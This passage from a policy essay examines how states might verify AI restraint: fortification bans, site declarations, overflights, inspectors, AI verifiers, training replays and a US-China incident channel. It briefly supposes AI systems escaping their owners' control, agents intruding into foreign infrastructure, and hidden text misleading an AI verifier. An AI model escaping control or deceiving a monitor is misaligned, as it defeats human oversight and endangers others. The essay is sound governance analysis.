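A state intent on breakout could obey all these limits and still keep a copy of its model in an old bunker, with enough chips to run it. Selective hardening leaves the large training site exposed, but a strike there might not eliminate the models already trained.

### Promises not to fortify

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make this restraint formal, but they do not specify what an understanding against fortification would contain. Barnett and Scher raise one possibility as a research question: an international ban on putting data centers in bunkers or on submarines. A treaty would have to settle several definitions. The numbers in this table are invented to show the difficulties:

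| What the treaty must define | A possible rule | How a state could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Which sites count | Any site with over 50 megawatts of AI computing | Build several sites of 49 megawatts, or install more efficient chips |
| Depth | No computer halls under more than two meters of soil, rock or concrete | Dig halls for "storage" and move the chips in later |
| Missile defense | No interceptors for ballistic missiles within 50 kilometers | Station them to protect a nearby base, or bring them in during a crisis |
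| Share of computing | No more than 2 percent of national AI capacity in protected sites | Overstate the national total |

Governments would want the last rule so that a few megawatts of military computing could survive an attack. But a percentage limit could allow far more than that. If a country had 20 gigawatts of AI capacity, 2 percent would be 400 megawatts, about two-fifths of what the largest AI site now has. A fixed limit of ten megawatts would be safer, although negotiators would have to lower it as chips improved.

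A rival could verify a ban on burying data centers better than most other limits. The racks of a gigawatt data center need almost 50,000 square meters of floor. Digging halls of that area, eight meters high, would remove 400,000 cubic meters of solid rock, or about 600,000 once broken. At 15 cubic meters per truck, that is 40,000 loads, or 55 a day for two years. An owner could pass the work off as mining or move into an existing mine, so a treaty would have to cover mines as well. It would also have to forbid caverns fitted with power and cooling, even if they held no racks, because technicians could install the racks in a fraction of the time it took to dig.

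Most arms treaties let a party withdraw, often after six months' notice, as the ABM Treaty did. This would be tolerable for a promise not to bury data centers, because a state that withdrew and started digging would need more than three years to finish, and its rivals could watch. A promise not to defend data centers with missile interceptors would give rivals much less warning, because the state could have launchers in place on the day the notice ran out.

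Barnett and Scher use the term "breakout time" for how long a country would need to secretly exceed permitted AI capabilities. They argue that a regime based on threats of sabotage can stay stable only if rivals can notice and respond within that time. Countries could lengthen it by dismantling data centers and chip factories, much as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. They would give up far more this way than by agreeing not to fortify their data centers. But limits on fortification alone might not stop a project that is close to success, because it could finish before rivals respond, and a longer breakout time would address that weakness.

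The treaty would also need an exception for countries under attack, such as the United Arab Emirates. But an American or Chinese developer could then rent the protected halls there for its most advanced work. To prevent this, the parties would have to count each site by who uses its chips, and outsiders often do not know who that is.

### Declarations and common standards

A promise not to fortify data centers would not stop rumors of fortification, so governments would need some way to check those rumors. The simplest way is for owners to publish the location, power capacity, main users and any protection against air attack of each data center they are building, before anyone asks.

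A rival could verify much of this from satellite images, but not what the chips are for. The owner would give up keeping the site's location secret, but large sites cannot count on that secrecy anyway. Iran, for example, released a purported map of Stargate UAE before the site's location was public.

A duty to declare sites is useful mainly because it makes undeclared ones suspicious. Iran's failure to report Fordow raised suspicion because Iran was required to report it. No comparable rule covers data centers, so an unannounced one may reflect only commercial secrecy. Barnett and Scher think early agreements against secrecy may be critical, and that tracking every AI chip from now on could make a secret data center much less likely. The locations of perhaps a million existing chips would be unknown at the start, but those chips would matter less each year as they aged.

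A state planning a breakout could declare its site accurately and lie only about the purpose. It would hide its plan even better by training its model in a busy commercial data center, where every published figure would be true.

Common security standards would make ordinary protection less suspicious. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wants a data center standard partly so that companies can prove their security to investors, insurers and customers. The same standard could also reassure rival states, though IAPS does not propose it for that purpose. If the law required guards, vetting and drone screens at every large data center, a rival would learn nothing from seeing them at any one site. Anything beyond the standard, such as a cavern, would then stand out more.

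A published security standard would not make data centers less secure, provided it described the required results and not the position of every camera. The main danger is that a government would gradually raise the requirements until they included blast-proof roofs and interceptors. A rival would then see the country's whole AI industry becoming harder to attack while every site complied with the standard.

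### Overflights and inspectors

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty of 1992 as a model for letting rivals observe one another. Its members could fly unarmed aircraft over each other's entire territory, with observers from the host country on board, and photograph objects as small as about 30 centimeters across. Every member could obtain copies of the images.

Observation flights like those under the 1992 Open Skies Treaty would add less today than they did then, because commercial satellites now take pictures almost as sharp. But both governments would accept the flights' photographs as genuine, and could discuss them without revealing what their spy satellites can do. An aircraft could also fly below cloud and carry a heat sensor. The flights would take away almost none of the data center's protection. However, the treaty gave the host at least 72 hours' notice before observers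 arrived, which is more than enough time to drive a missile launcher away, and photographs of a roof can't show what the chips inside are computing.

The treaty's history is discouraging. The United States accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and left in 2020, and Russia left the following year. China never joined, so the United States and China would have to negotiate any arrangement from scratch.

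Inspectors on the ground could see much more. They could count racks, look for reinforced ceilings and check that the building matched its declaration. But they could also learn how the owner connects its chips, which doors the guards watch and where a missile would do the most damage. An inspector might plant a listening device or recruit an engineer. The strictest security standards are meant to keep such people, and any equipment they bring, out of the most sensitive rooms.

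This fear has a basis, since American officials acknowledged in 1999 that their intelligence services had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for spying. But inspectors can work under tighter limits. Under the New START treaty, Americans and Russians counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers concealed the warheads' shape, so inspectors learned the number they needed and little else. Designing such a cover for a data center is much harder, because the information a rival most wants is in the code and the data.

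Researchers also disagree about why a state would let inspectors in. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of a maiming attack to give rivals the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish forbidden AI research if it needs inspections to detect it. Rivals would have to threaten something else, such as the wider economy, and a state that admitted inspectors under blackmail would have strong reason to deceive them.

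Satellite images weaken this objection somewhat. A rival that sees a gigawatt site can threaten its owner for refusing to explain it, even without knowing what is inside. But such threats would target harmless projects as well as dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states will not rush to adopt verification without a strong reason, which mutual vulnerability could provide. That is plausible for governments that already fear each other's projects, but less so for one that regards its data centers as ordinary businesses and sees a demand to explain them as espionage.

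### Checking the computation without copying it

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest using AI systems as inspectors, an idea they call speculative. An AI verifier would examine a project's code and commands inside the data center and report only whether the owner was keeping to the agreed limits. The owner could erase the verifier once it had finished, but a human expert would remember the code.

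Such a report could be as short as one yes-or-no answer a week, which would reveal at most 52 bits of information a year, while a two-terabyte model contains about 16 trillion bits. The owner would still want to approve the questions, since the answers to a few well-chosen ones could expose a valuable research secret.

Making the verdict trustworthy is harder than making it short. An owner could show the verifier false records, or hide text in the code to mislead it. The rival would suspect that a verifier supplied by the owner always answered yes, while the owner would suspect that one supplied by the rival could secretly send data out. The two governments would need to test the same software, run it on computers that neither could secretly alter, and confirm that it covered the work of every chip.

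Researchers have tested some of the methods this would require. Gargiulo and Kulp distinguished training from other work with a probe on a single chip's power supply, but the method for recognizing training across a whole data center has worked only on simulated data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent approaches, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Engineers have not yet built many of the necessary tools or tested them against a determined cheat.

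Inspectors could also check an owner's records by repeating some of the training, as Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The owner would save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the data and code. Inspectors would choose two successive copies, rerun the training between them and see whether they got the same result. False records would probably fail this test, but it would not catch chips that the owner had left out of the records, so inspectors would also need to know how many chips there are.

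Even with these techniques, states would still have to decide what the rules should forbid. Hendrycks has suggested, as an example, thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI points out that progress toward this is gradual, so a state could take many small steps without any of them clearly justifying a response. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make a model much more capable after its main training ends. A verifier could therefore count chips or confirm that a person had approved each experiment, but could not simply report that a project was safe for the rest of the world.

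For now, inspections would work best for checking modest physical claims. A government could let foreign inspectors confirm, without going near the computers, that a site had no interceptors and no second set of halls below the first. A rival would then know whether the site was becoming harder to destroy, which is what creates the pressure to strike early.

### The US-China channel

The United States and China have begun to set up a way to talk about AI in a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that American officials announced plans for an incident line before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September. In the official texts that followed, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments agreed to create a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese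 text refers to AI and the American one to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a way for either country to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report on his speech, reports that he said the two sides were still setting it up. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defined an incident and who would be at each end of the line.

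Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability", but neither side announced a major breakthrough. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how it would work. Even a firm agreement would not stop a human from ordering a strike on a data center.

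The sentences announcing the channel do not mention data centers. A government could probably use the channel if an AI system escaped its owner's control or someone attacked a computing site. It is less clear whether a new cavern would count as an incident.

The channel could still be useful if a training site suddenly failed and its owner suspected sabotage. But a rival would deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty. MAIM makes this problem worse, because covert sabotage is supposed to look like an ordinary fault. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher also quoted in The Straits Times, sees the same problem with runaway AI agents, because it is unclear how either government would prove that it had not sent agents that got into the other country's sensitive infrastructure.

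Advance notice would be easier to believe. A government could tell its rival that it was about to install drone defenses at a data center because of a terrorist threat, and state which defenses it would not install. The rival could check the physical part of that claim by satellite, and the owner would give up no protection. Notice of a plan to bury a site is riskier, because it would start the period in which a rival might strike. But the rival would soon see the digging, and would be more suspicious if it had not been told.

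Governments also need information to report through the channel, and Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that American and Chinese AI companies do not currently supply it. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal office for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. In China, several agencies share oversight of AI.

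The White House accord that American companies signed in September fills little of this gap. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. These commitments concern the behavior of models and do not cover physical defenses such as blast walls or interceptors.

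A communication channel works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly and his colleagues recommend a "habit of talking" before the first crisis. Officials could practice by discussing routine matters such as planned construction at data centers.

### The case against staying exposed

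Every form of restraint requires an owner to remain vulnerable to some kind of attack. After Iran's drones set Amazon's buildings on fire, nobody could expect the Emirati government to leave the next campus undefended for the sake of stability between the United States and China. Ukrainian companies are in the same position. An owner that stays exposed also has to trust its rivals' judgment, and may lose a harmless data center because a foreign analyst misread a photograph.

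Leaving computer security weak is even harder to justify. Criminals and terrorists could also use a gap left open for a rival's spies, and a stolen model could help them. A security system that admitted foreign agencies but stopped thieves would have to tell them apart correctly every time, and companies may not even know who has broken in. According to IAPS, OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a 2023 breach because it had judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no link to a foreign government.

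Supporters of restraint can reply that owners should size their protection to the attackers they actually face. This works fairly well for physical attacks. Terrorists have truck bombs and small drones, and an owner in Texas can stop most of those without building underground. An owner in the Gulf also needs defenses against Iranian missiles, but the Emirates have no leading AI project of their own, so those defenses should alarm other states less. They would cause more alarm if an American company moved its frontier training to a site they protect.

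The reply is weaker for computer security, because the best state agencies are still better at hacking than criminals are. IAPS notes that foreign hackers often get into high-security government systems, and that Chinese groups have stayed inside critical American networks for months or years. An owner could therefore improve its defenses a good deal without shutting out every spy. But better AI may help criminals catch up. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent refers to "dangerous" Chinese AI models that attackers already use. If criminals could soon hack as well as a government agency, a defense that stopped them would stop most spies too.

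Owners would do better to make their computers as secure as they can and offer rivals openness in exchange. A rival would lose some chances to steal documents, but inspections and declarations could replace some of the lost information. It would also be less able to sabotage a project quietly, an ability that proponents of MAIM consider essential. Hendrycks and colleagues mention "joint off-switches" as another way to restrain a project, and Barnett and Scher ask what a politically acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like. With such a switch, an owner could harden its site against everyone else while still leaving its rival a way to shut the site down.

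But if the rival could use the switch alone, it could shut down hospitals, banks and military systems that depended on the same chips. A hacker who found the switch might be able to do the same. If both governments had to agree, the switch would be useless against a breakout, because the state attempting one would refuse. Neither government is likely to accept such a device soon. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that even an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future."

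The American or Chinese government could show some restraint without a treaty. It could publish a security standard, list its largest data centers and announce that it would not station ballistic missile defenses beside them. Leaving out those defenses would cost nothing at first, and the government could reverse the decision if its rival started building data centers underground.
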